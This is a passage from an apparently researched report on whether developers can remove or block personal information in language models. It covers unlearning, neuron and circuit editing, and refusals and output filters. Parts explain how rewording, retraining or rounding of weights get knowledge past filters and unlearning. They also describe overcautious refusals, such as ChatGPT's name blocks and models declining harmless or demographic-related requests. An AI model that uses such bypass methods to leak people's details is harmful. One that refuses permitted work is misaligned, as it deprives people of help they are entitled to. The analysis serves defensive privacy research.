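| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for other forgetting | 0.8% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| SalUn, which changes only the most relevant weights | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 0.9% |

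Zhang and colleagues found strong recovery with real 4-bit rounding, so the danger seems to depend on both the unlearning method and the type of compression. Developers can deal with this uncertainty by testing the compressed version that people will use.

Khan and Sohel also argue that no method combines strong forgetting, usefulness and resistance to rounding. They required accuracy of no more than 5 per cent on the forgotten questions, both before and after simulated 4-bit rounding, and at least 50 per cent on the others. Their method met the forgetting limits in all three runs, but the model was useless because its accuracy on the other questions was under 5 per cent. SalUn came closest to meeting all the limits, and with its originally published settings it met them in one run out of three. This suggests that the combination is possible but hard to achieve reliably.

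### Recovery by further training

Anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model further, which may restore what it was made to forget. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which further training recovered more than 88 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. The knowledge can also return by accident. In Khan and Sohel's tests, brief fine-tuning on unrelated material raised accuracy on the forgotten questions from 2.8 to 43.6 per cent in the model treated with gradient ascent.

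Recovery doesn't always show that the information was still in the weights, because a model trained on the deleted facts themselves may learn them again. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model recovers in a single training step, even though its developer had excluded the data completely.

Xiao and colleagues used a test that largely avoids this problem. They tried to make a model forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80 per cent of them, and asked it about the other 20 per cent. They split the facts so that one group revealed as little as possible about the other. If the model can answer questions about the facts left out of the retraining, it had probably kept them.

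They also offer an explanation. A model's internal activity varies mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Unlearning changes the activity mainly along these directions, and training on other texts easily pushes it back. Xiao and colleagues estimate the share of the change that further training reverses along a given direction as

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is how much the activity varies in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If training reverses 95 per cent of the change along a major direction, it reverses only about 3 per cent along one with a hundredth of the variation.

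Xiao and colleagues' method therefore concentrates unlearning in the minor directions. On a multiple-choice test about cybersecurity, the original model scored 57.6 per cent. A standard unlearning method reduced this to 27.3 per cent, but further training brought it back to 55.8. When Xiao and colleagues added both their technique and an earlier one based on a similar idea, the score after further training was 31.6 per cent, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With only the earlier technique added, the score was 37.2, so that technique accounts for most of the improvement. These experiments covered hazardous topics and the dates of historical events, so they don't show how well the method would work on personal details.

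Li and colleagues report progress with a different approach. Their training software repeatedly searches for changes to the model's internal activity that would revive the forgotten facts, then adjusts the weights to resist those changes. Models treated with older methods regained more than 60 per cent accuracy within 20 steps of further training, while theirs recovered much less. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also resisted recovery better than older ones, but not as well as retraining. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method with nearly perfect forgetting scores on TOFU, but the forgetting weakened when researchers trained the model on the forgotten answers again. Any model can learn from new data, so this result is weaker evidence of failure than a poor result on a test like Xiao and colleagues'.

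### Deleting data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that "unlearning" covers two different goals: removing the influence of certain data on the model, and stopping the model from outputting certain information. Achieving either doesn't guarantee the other. Most methods for language models only suppress outputs, and *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that the suppressed information can often still be recovered from a model's intermediate layers.

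Deletion has the opposite weakness. Suppose a woman has her medical records removed and the developer retrains the model without them. If a user types in her age, address and other public details, the model may still correctly infer her illness from what it learned from similar patients' records. Bogen and colleagues use a case like this to show that even perfect removal can't guarantee what a model will output. Removal is enough if the woman only objects to the company using her records, but not if she wants her illness to stay private.

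Suppression may nevertheless be enough when a company keeps the weights on its own computers, because chatbot users can't round the weights or train them further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, argues similarly that a method reduces risk even if it only makes a dangerous ability harder to restore, particularly for models that outsiders can use but not download. If nobody can get the chatbot to produce Dave's number, a trace of it in the weights does him little practical harm.

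Suppression often fails against ordinary prompts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) says that recent studies consistently recovered forgotten information by methods as simple as rephrasing or translating questions. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, they can also undo the suppression, perhaps unintentionally. Thieves who copy the weights can do anything with the model that the company could.

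If a model's weights are already public, the developer can release a corrected version but can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* adds that someone with both versions may be able to reconstruct the deleted text by comparing them, so the correction could expose the person who asked for it.

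## Can developers find personal information inside a model and remove it?

Researchers can find parts of a model that help it output particular personal details, and changing those parts makes the details appear much less often. But nobody has yet shown that this kind of search finds everything a model has stored about a person, or that other prompts can't bring the details back.

### What a promise would need

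Suppose Dave, the plumber, wants an AI company to delete his phone number, and the company tries to remove it from the existing model. To promise Dave that the number is gone, the engineers would have to find every place in the weights that holds it and every pathway through which it can reach the output. They would then have to remove it without damaging the rest of the model and show that no input can still make the model output it.

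Testing alone can't show that no prompt will recover the number. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts can be far longer. The engineers would need to show, from the way the model works, that the number was only in certain places and that they have removed it from all of them. They would therefore need a complete search both to guide the edit and to support this argument. Differential privacy avoids the problem because its proof is about the training procedure. Most unlearning methods don't attempt a search.

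### The parts that researchers edit

A language model is a stack of layers. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for each possible next token.

Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, such as a name at the start of the sentence. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately, using thousands of units called neurons. In simplified form, its output is a sum:

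output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is how strongly neuron i responds to the current text, and vᵢ is its output vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes some tokens more probable and others less. If a neuron responds strongly to "call Dave on" and its output vector makes the first digit of Dave's phone number more probable, the neuron helps produce the leak.

Because the contributions add up, researchers can estimate how much each one favours a particular digit. They can then set a neuron's response to zero, change its output vector, or cut a connection between components. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so switching off one that helps to produce Dave's number could also damage output that has nothing to do with him. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is "superposition", in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading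 each concept over many of them.

### Privacy neurons

DEPN, a method from 2023, looks for "privacy neurons". It scores neurons by how much they contribute to private details and sets the activations of the highest-scoring ones to zero. In *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also works when the question is in a different language from the training data.

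The researchers used 4,434 short texts about invented people, giving their names, jobs, phone numbers and email addresses. They fine-tuned three models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on the English versions and then asked about the people in six languages. A correct token scored 1 if the model ranked it first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. DEPN lowered the average score by 23.2 per cent for questions in English, but by only 10.0 to 13.8 per cent in the other five languages.

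To find out why, Dong and colleagues converted the activity at each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. In an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, the correct details began to rise in the ranking of likely tokens around layer 14, close to where the activity for different languages was most similar. The activity for different languages diverged in the last few layers. A detail learned in English can therefore reach a Chinese answer through neurons that an English-only search would miss.

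One method searches for neurons linked to personal information in six languages. It switches off the neurons that matter in all six, along with those that matter only in the language of the question. Together these make up between 2.7 and 4.5 per cent of a model's neurons. The method lowered the average score from 0.60 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen2.5. DEPN, another method, lowered both scores to 0.53.

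A score of 0.43 is still high. A model would get about that score if it always ranked the correct token second or third, so repeated tries might still produce many of the details. The researchers also found the extra neurons only because they tested those languages, and a seventh language might use other neurons.

The edit also made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Researchers measure this with perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. Llama's perplexity rose from 22.7 to 25.4.

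### Cutting the connections

Hughes, Duddu and colleagues (2025), in *PATCH*, cite evidence that switching off neurons can reduce leaks of one type of personal information while increasing leaks of another. They instead looked for circuits, which are sets of attention heads and connections that together produce a behaviour.

The researchers fine-tuned six small models, with 117 million to 1.7 billion weights, on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. To find the circuit for names, they took 1,000 passages and made a second version of each with a different name, for example changing "Mr. John Smith" to "Mr. Heidi Smith". They compared the model's activity on the two versions and scored each connection by how much it helped the model predict the original name. They did the same for locations and for words about race or nationality.

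For each type of information, PATCH selects the top 5 or 1 per cent of connections by score. It then edits only the connections that appear in all three selections, setting them to zero or replacing them with their average value.

Hughes and colleagues measured leaks with the test that Lukas and colleagues had applied to fine-tuned models. In the medium-sized version of GPT-2, PATCH reduced the share of details that leaked from 8.5 to 1.2 per cent, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. In the large version, the share fell from about 11 to 1.8 per cent. Hughes and colleagues report a reduction of 80 to 86 per cent across the models in their results section, but a maximum of 65 per cent in their abstract.

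These reductions are large, but the search wasn't complete. Hughes and colleagues checked each circuit by measuring how well the model predicted the details when only that circuit worked normally. The circuits recovered more than 75 per cent of the original performance, so other parts of the model may also have contributed. Any two types of personal information shared only 23 to 50 per cent of their most important connections. PATCH edits only the connections that all three types share, so it deliberately leaves in place those that matter only for names.

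Hughes and colleagues also applied PATCH to models they had fine-tuned with differential privacy. The share of personal details that leaked fell below 1 per cent in most cases. In the large version of GPT-2, however, about 80 per cent of the personal details that still appeared really came from the training data, so an attacker who saw one could be fairly confident that it was real.

This combination also weakens the mathematical guarantee, which covers later changes to the weights only if they don't use the private data again. Hughes and colleagues used the private records to choose which connections to cut, and they acknowledge that the reported ε doesn't account for this step. They suggest using a separate dataset to find the circuits, which would keep the guarantee intact.

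### Rewriting a memorised passage

Knowing where a model stores a fact may not help developers choose where to edit it. In 2023, Hase and other researchers tested this with a technique called causal tracing. The researcher garbles part of a question so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restores the model's original activity one piece at a time to see which piece brings the answer back. The results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit, and the team could change a fact by editing layers where the tracing had not located it.

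If engineers can suppress Dave's number by editing a layer that doesn't hold it, a successful edit is no evidence that they have found where the number is stored, which matters for any promise they make to him.

Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*, cite this result as a reason not to pick out a few layers in advance. Their method, PME, starts with personal details that the model has already leaked and the training text that comes before each one. It then works as follows:

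1. The software chooses a harmless replacement, such as "mail@domain.com" for an email address.
2. It finds a new version of the model's final list of numbers that would make the replacement the most probable output.
3. It estimates how much each layer contributed to the original leak and gives each layer a matching share of the change.
4. It edits the feed-forward block of every layer to produce that share.

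For the last step, the method treats part of each block as a memory that turns an input pattern, or key, into an output, or value. It changes the weights by

Δ = (V* − V₀) K*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K*K*ᵀ)⁻¹

where K* contains the keys for the leaked passages, V₀ the values they produce now and V* the values they should produce. K₀ contains keys from ordinary text, which the researchers sampled from Wikipedia. Including it keeps the edit from changing the outputs for other text too much.

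Ruzzetti and colleagues tested GPT-J on email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses from its public training data. When they gave the model the 50, 100 or 200 tokens before each detail, it leaked 564, 749 and 866 details, or 2,179 in all. (Their summary gives 2,655, which seems to count 476 leaked email addresses twice.) After PME, the model leaked five. Prompts that only named the person produced 114 leaks before PME and none after.

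PME did little damage to the model. On ordinary text, the edited model's continuations scored about 0.9 for similarity to the original model's, where 1 means identical. Its scores on most standard tests barely changed. PME didn't make the model leak any correct details it hadn't leaked before. It worked less well on a smaller model with 1.3 billion weights, which still leaked 16 of the 75 web addresses it had leaked before the edit at the longest prompt length.

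PME has the best results for personal details of any editing method here, but they cover only details the researchers already knew about. It can't protect someone whose number the company never thought to look for, and it offers no way to edit a secret that depends on context, such as Bob's messages about Alice's divorce. The model may also have inferred some of the email addresses rather than memorised them, in which case it could infer them again from a different prompt.

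The tests were also fairly gentle. Ruzzetti and colleagues note that further work should examine attacks that make many tries for each detail.

### What happens after more tries

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, did test more attempts. They searched the public training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, for passages it might have memorised. Of 6,831 candidates, the model reproduced only 634 closely enough to count as memorised when it generated the text by itself. These were general passages from books and web pages, not personal details.

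The method changes neurons' output vectors but not their responses. It selects a token in the passage, finds neurons that make that token more probable, and edits their vectors to make it less probable, while changing their effect on other tokens as little as possible. It repeats this with other tokens until it has made five changes for the passage.

Some tokens are much harder to suppress than others. With the settings that Hakimi and colleagues used, a neuron that originally favoured the token ends up with

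new effect = old effect × (1 − 21c)

where c is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. If c is 0.2, the effect reverses and becomes more than three times as strong. If c is 0.02, 58 per cent of the original effect remains. In a simpler version that edited only one position in each passage, all 28 passages with typical c values below 0.05 were still recoverable. Among 256 passages with values of at least 0.2, this fell to 43 per cent.

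Hakimi and colleagues compared their method with REVS, an earlier method that averaged 376 changes per passage. They first had each edited model generate its most probable continuation, then generated 21 outputs using several ways of choosing tokens. They also checked whether each edit stopped the model from correctly predicting the same tokens in other texts. Finally, they applied 100 edits to one copy of the model, which had a perplexity of 16.6 before the edits.

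| Method | Recovered in one try | Recovered in 21 outputs | Other predictions of the same tokens spoiled | Rise in perplexity after 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector editing, 5 changes | 14.5% | 24.5% | 19.3% | 52.9 |
| Output vector editing, 20 changes | 1.1% | 2.1% | 53.3% | 255.2 |
| REVS | 12.6% | 32.0% | 4.1% | 2.1 |

REVS looks slightly better than the five-change version in the single-try test but clearly worse with 21 outputs, so a developer who tests too little could choose the wrong method. Making 20 changes nearly eliminates recovery but spoils more than half of the other predictions. If a developer made 20 changes to hide Dave's area code, the model might also get worse at giving the public numbers of businesses in his town.

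The damage from many edits was also unpredictable. With five changes per passage, perplexity rose by 1.3 after 50 edits, but by between 1.5 and 108 after 100, depending on the order of the edits. A company with thousands of deletion requests would need to avoid this. Editing hundreds of details with PME did little damage, so the problem can be avoided, but the two experiments used different models and PME's recovery tests were easier. On the three other models that Hakimi and colleagues tried, REVS suppressed more passages than output vector editing, so the ranking in the table doesn't hold for every model.

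All 21 outputs came from the original prompt. In 2023, Patil, Hase and Bansal used a leading editing method to delete facts from GPT-J, then tried to recover them by rephrasing the question and by examining the model's intermediate layers. They succeeded up to 38 per cent of the time. Their defences stopped some of these attacks but not all. Hakimi and colleagues say that their own method reduces reproduction under the conditions they tested but doesn't establish that the information is gone.

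### Separating memorised text by loss curvature

All of these methods need examples of the information to remove. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for a general difference between the weights a model uses to recite text and those it uses for everything else. If such a difference exists, a developer could remove memorised details without knowing what they are.

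The difference they studied is curvature. Training makes the loss as low as it can, so changing the weights afterwards usually raises it. Near a low point, a small change in a particular direction raises the loss by roughly

½ × curvature × (size of the change)²

In a direction with high curvature, even a tiny change to the model's weights makes its predictions much worse. For a single memorised passage, some directions have very high curvature, because slightly different weights would no longer produce the exact text.

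However, different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 for Dave's post and zero for the other 999,999 texts in a collection. Its average curvature is only 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Averaging over many texts therefore makes the directions used for memorised passages look flat compared with those that many texts share.

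Calculating the curvature exactly is impossible for a large model, because it would require a number for every pair of weights. For 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC, which handles one block of weights W at a time. They ran about 20 million tokens of training data through the model and recorded the activity entering each block and the gradients coming back to it. From these records they calculated two sets of directions, uᵢ for the gradients and vⱼ for the activity, and rewrote the block as a sum of components:

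W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

The average curvature of each component is about λᵢ × μⱼ, where λᵢ and μⱼ measure how strongly the gradients and the activity, respectively, vary in those two directions. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, which together made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a later model in the OLMo family.

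Before editing anything, the researchers checked whether memorised text activates the flat components more than other text does. At layer 22, the flattest half of the components responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised text, while the 10 per cent with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text. The separation is real but partial, since both kinds of text activate both kinds of component.

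The main test used passages that the model had memorised. Given a prompt of 64 tokens, the original model reproduced the next 48 tokens exactly in 99.9 per cent of cases, while the edited model did so in 3.4 per cent. The edited model's output matched at least three-quarters of the passage in 8.8 per cent of cases.

The researchers also tested the edit on famous historical quotations that they had not used in choosing it. The share of quotations whose last eight tokens the model completed correctly fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. After an earlier method, which uses examples of memorised text to select which weights to switch off, the model still completed 60 per cent. This result is the strongest evidence for the curvature approach, because that approach suppressed much more text that nobody had listed. However, Merullo and colleagues did need some known examples to decide which layers to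 edit.

But the edit also damaged other abilities. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and some tasks suffered much more than others:

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

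In one word problem, the edited model used the same words as the original model to work out correctly that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

The likely reason is that rare facts and exact calculations also depend on components that few texts use. The model still recalled facts that probably appear often in training data, such as the largest city in a country, almost as well as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies, among the rarest facts tested, fell by 78 per cent. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorised the sums or had a precise method of calculation that used rarely needed components. In either case, average curvature measures how widely a model uses a component and not whether its contents are private, so it may not distinguish the name of a company's chief executive from Dave's phone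 number. Differential privacy causes a similar problem for rare facts.

The separation was cleaner in a model that classifies photographs. Merullo and colleagues gave 10 per cent of its training images random labels, which the model could learn only by memorising them. The edit cut the model's recall of these labels from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The random labels contained nothing worth keeping. Separation is harder in language models because much of their useful knowledge also consists of one-off details.

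The model also partly resumed reciting memorised text when the researchers varied the position of the prompt. The average run of correct tokens doubled from 6.6 to 13.3, which is more than enough for a phone number. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memorised text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### Training a model to keep memorised text apart

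Personal information is hard to find in a trained model partly because ordinary training stores memorised details wherever doing so reduces the loss. Some researchers have instead tried to control where training stores them.

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing. The developer labels certain training texts and reserves part of the model for them. When the model trains on a labelled text, the software updates only the reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. The method worked even when only some of the relevant texts had labels, which matters because no detector finds all the personal information in a large dataset.

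In 2025, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan proposed memorisation sinks, a training method designed to make memorised text easier to remove without anyone having to label what is private. Each training document has an identifier that switches on its own small set of extra neurons whenever the document appears. Details found only in that document tend to build up in those neurons, while the shared neurons learn what many documents have in common. Removing the extra neurons should then remove much of the memorised text. In tests on models with around a billion weights, the method isolated memorised text without losing general language ability. Ghosal and colleagues also found that ordinary training entangles memorised sentences with general language skills, which helps explain why later edits cause damage.

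Memorisation sinks and gradient routing don't strictly confine private details to one part of the model. If they did, a developer would know where the details were without having to interpret the model. With memorisation sinks, the shared neurons also train on every document, so they may retain some details from each. With gradient routing, the other weights develop alongside the reserved part and can depend on it indirectly. SISA, which divides training data into shards, guarantees removal because the models trained on other shards never receive the deleted text.

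Repeated information is another likely weakness of memorisation sinks. If Dave's phone number appears at the bottom of 300 different emails, each email has its own identifier, so the shared neurons would probably learn the number as something many documents have in common. Both methods also have to be part of the original training, so they can't help with models that people already use.

### Detecting recitation as it happens

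A developer could leave the information in the model and watch for signs that the model is about to recite it. The experiments on curvature and privacy neurons suggest that such signs exist. Memorised text produces a different pattern of activity from other text on average, and in Dong and colleagues' tests the correct details became visible about halfway through the layers, before the model produced any output.

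An average difference isn't enough for reliable detection, however, because a detector has to classify each reply separately. Suppose one reply in 10,000 contains memorised text, and a detector catches 99 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary replies. In a million replies, it would catch 99 of the 100 containing memorised text and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The detector could still be useful for choosing which replies to check more carefully.

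Recitation also differs from a privacy leak. A model may show the same signs when it quotes the Gettysburg Address as when it quotes a medical record, and it may show none of them when it guesses Anna Berg's email address from her name. The detector would need a second signal for whether the information is private in that setting. The experiments in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* suggest that models' internal activity could supply one.

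Unlike editing, monitoring leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't damage the model's arithmetic. Developers need only a signal reliable enough to act on, not a full account of where the model stores each detail. But monitoring works only while the developer runs the model, because someone with a copy of the weights can run it without the monitor.

### How close is a full understanding?

To search a model completely for Dave's number, researchers would need to understand models much better than they do today, and two of the leading interpretability teams no longer treat full understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach", though they don't rule it out. The team now chooses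 tasks with measurable results.

Part of the reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's mixed activity into simpler patterns. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would make any activity inside a model easier to interpret. The autoencoders did poorly on several practical tasks, including unlearning, but remained useful for exploration. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he doesn't expect researchers to understand enough to give "the kind of robust guarantees that some people want from interpretability".

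Anthropic's team announced a similar shift in December 2026. One reason, Lindsey writes, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need tools that examine internal activity. Anthropic already uses some of these tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This work could help detect leaks, but it isn't an attempt to list everything a model contains.

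Other recent evidence is more encouraging. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, the interpretability company where Merullo and colleagues also work, argues that researchers have exaggerated how much individual neurons mix different functions. The paper estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

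If this holds for other models, it should make searches easier and edits less likely to damage something unrelated, because an engineer could look up what a neuron does before switching it off. But a neuron with a single function can still affect many people's information. If a neuron makes digits more likely after the words "call me on", it helps to produce Dave's number along with everyone else's, and switching it off would affect them all. The model may produce Dave's particular number through a combination of many such neurons, none of which is specific to him.

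The remaining 10 per cent of neurons, or 35,000 in a model with 350,000, would have no single main job, and any of them might help to produce the number. Even a correct description of every neuron would not show which combinations of neurons an unusual prompt could activate. Engineers would still need to build an argument from those descriptions that covers every possible prompt, and no one has yet done this for a phone number in a large language model.

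## Can refusals and output filters block leaks?

Refusals and output filters block many leaks, but a determined attacker can often get around them. Developers can train a model to decline requests for personal information and run separate software that checks prompts and answers. Both measures leave the information inside the model, so nobody has to find it there, but they protect people only while the developer controls how others use the model.

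### What each layer can see

Developers train refusals by fine-tuning the model on requests for private details and rewarding answers that decline. If someone then asks for Dave the plumber's home number, the opening words of a refusal become more probable than the first digit, but the weights may still hold the number. *ParaPO* (2025) describes training that makes a model more likely to produce paraphrases than memorised text, and finds that the model keeps the exact text and can still recite it when its instructions allow this. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) compares 26 models on cultural questions and finds that safety training made models refuse more of the sensitive ones, but the answers they still gave were no less accurate. This suggests that the training blocked knowledge without erasing it.

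A model can base a refusal on the whole conversation, but it can't verify who is typing, so it can't confirm that a user who writes "I'm Dave, what's my number?" is Dave. It also normally has no record of other people's conversations, so it can't detect that the same request has already arrived 1,000 times in slightly different words.

Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks the prompt before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. Some filters search for listed strings or familiar formats, and others use a second language model to judge the meaning. A filter can use information that the model lacks, such as how many requests an account has made. But an input filter runs before there is an answer to check. An output filter may have only the answer's text, and it can't tell from ten digits alone whether they are Dave's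 home number, the number he advertises, or digits that the model made up.

Using refusals and an output filter together gives more protection than using either alone. If each fails once in 100 attacks and their failures are independent, both will fail in one attack in 10,000. The real rate will often be higher, because an unusual prompt that gets past the model's training may also produce an unusual answer that the filter doesn't recognise.

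### How an exact-match filter works

The simplest output filter blocks exact copies of listed text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built one called MemFree, which works while the model is writing:

1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The software joins this token to the previous nine and checks whether the list contains that run of ten.
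3. If it does, the software sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another.

The output can therefore never contain a listed run. This guarantee holds for any model, even if no one understands its weights.

The list has to be small enough to search at every step, so MemFree stores it in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at zero. Each listed run sets a few of these bits to one, in positions that a formula calculates from the text. To check a new run, the software calculates its positions and reads those bits. Listed runs always have ones in all their positions, so the filter never misses them, and a single zero proves that a run is not on the list. If all the bits are ones, the run is probably on the list, but other entries may have set them by chance. With half of the bits set and ten positions per run, the filter would wrongly block about one unlisted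 run in 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

A filter holding every ten-token run from an 800-gigabyte training set took up 40.5 gigabytes. Ippolito and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out text that appeared only once, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. That would remove Dave's forum post from the filter. Even the full filter might not protect him, because a phone number can be shorter than ten tokens. The stored run would then include some of the words before the number, so the model could output the same digits after different words without triggering the filter. Storing shorter runs would catch more numbers but also block many ordinary phrases.

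A company could instead list the phone numbers themselves, but it would then have to keep a record of the details people want it to forget. The filter could also help users confirm a guess. If the chatbot always breaks off at one number, a user can infer that the number is on the list.

### Why rewording gets through

*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) argues that this kind of filter needs access to the training text and catches only exact matches. Ippolito and colleagues demonstrated the second limitation with GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which had an optional filter that blocked suggestions sharing roughly 150 characters with public code. When they made simple changes to the style of a prompt, Copilot output well-known code with superficial differences, and the filter let it through.

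Copilot's filter failed even when nobody was trying to get around it. Given ordinary passages that appeared many times in public data, Copilot sometimes continued them with different capitalization, small errors or altered spacing, and the filter missed the match. MemFree also missed near-copies when Ippolito and colleagues applied it to GPT-Neo. It made the output much less similar to the training text, especially for heavily repeated passages, without making the model worse at other tasks. But it changes a token only when that token would complete a run of tokens on its list, so most of a passage can remain. Many of the remaining near-copies were lists of numbers.

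Ippolito and colleagues also used a standard word-overlap score to count near-copies from models with no filter. In the worst case, they found twice as many near-copies as exact copies. They warn that the score misses some copies and counts passages that a human reader might not call copies.

Later methods try to steer the model away from memorised text instead of checking a list. Hakimi and colleagues describe several, including Anchored Decoding, which keeps a model's output close to that of a second model trained only on text whose licences permit it. Another, CP-Fuse, combines the predictions of two models. According to *Anchored Decoding* (2026), CP-Fuse assumes that developers can divide the protected text between the two models' training data so that neither model has memorised what the other has. These methods were designed for copyright and work less well for personal information.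 A developer can put each novel in only one model's training data, but Dave's phone number may be on pages in both halves. Training on paraphrases is also a poor fit, because a phone number can't be paraphrased.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a prompt produced an error message and ended the chat. The same happened with the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* also lists Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

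Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after it falsely said that police had arrested him for bribery, and Turley had objected to an accusation of sexual harassment that it invented. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data. Zittrain had made no such request. Techdirt concludes that OpenAI had programmed the chatbot to stop at certain names.

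Many people are named David Mayer, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which one the block was about. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, one was a theatre professor in Manchester who had travel cancelled and payments frozen in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI removed the block within days and said a tool had flagged the name by mistake.

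A filter that matches names can't distinguish between people named David Mayer, so protecting one of them also blocks the name for all the others and for anyone who wants to write about them. The person it is meant to protect may not welcome it either. Turley complained of being falsely accused and "then effectively erased by the program". The protection is also only partial, because the filter would miss an answer that described Hood by his office without naming him.

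Refusal training can also make models decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that models often refused to process reports from people described by their race, ethnicity or gender, which discarded useful information from the groups the refusals were supposed to protect. Telling the models to be careful made this worse. A model trained to avoid health information might similarly refuse to help a patient understand her own diagnosis.

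### How well current systems perform

Filters are good at recognising information with a fixed format and poor at recognising the rest. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) tested several filters on text in which models write out their reasoning before answering. One of them produced these results with the model DeepSeek-R1:

| Type of information | Items in the text | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 89 | 100% |
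| Hardware addresses of devices | 92 | 100% |
| Internet (IP) addresses | 100 | 52% |
| Phone numbers | 50 | 50% |
| US social security numbers | 50 | 26% |
| Dates of birth | 65 | 15% |
| Names | 100 | 0% |
| Jobs | 100 | 0% |

An email address always contains an @ sign, but the spelling of "Berg" doesn't show whether it is a surname or the German word for a mountain. Detectors that use language models can recognise many names but miss some, as the attempts to clean training data showed.

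Combining filters can work much better. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of systems that look up documents before answering, cites a test in English, Chinese and German in which 87.5 per cent of documents leaked some personal information. Using both a format filter on the answers and a model to judge the prompts reduced this to zero, though only for the prompts that the researchers tried. In another test, a defence reduced the success rate of attacks from 81.9 to 9.5 per cent.

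Refusal rates vary widely between products. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested commercial assistants that remember details about their users. ChatGPT responded safely 47.4 per cent of the time, Claude 44.4 per cent and the companion chatbot Replika 16.6 per cent. Open refusals on privacy or safety grounds were less common, ranging from 27.5 per cent for Gemini to 2.5 per cent for Replika. The assistants refused far more often for identifiers (31.3 per cent) than for preferences (4.8 per cent). That is a weakness because preferences can also be sensitive, and several together may identify someone.

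A test of the whole system also may not show whether the model or the filter stopped an attack. If the model already refuses most attacks, an added filter may get credit for refusals that the model would have made alone. The title of *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) refers to the share of refusals that actually came from a filter. The developer can easily measure the two separately because it runs both, but published results often give only the total. A company that relied on the total might add the filter to a different model and find that it blocked almost nothing.

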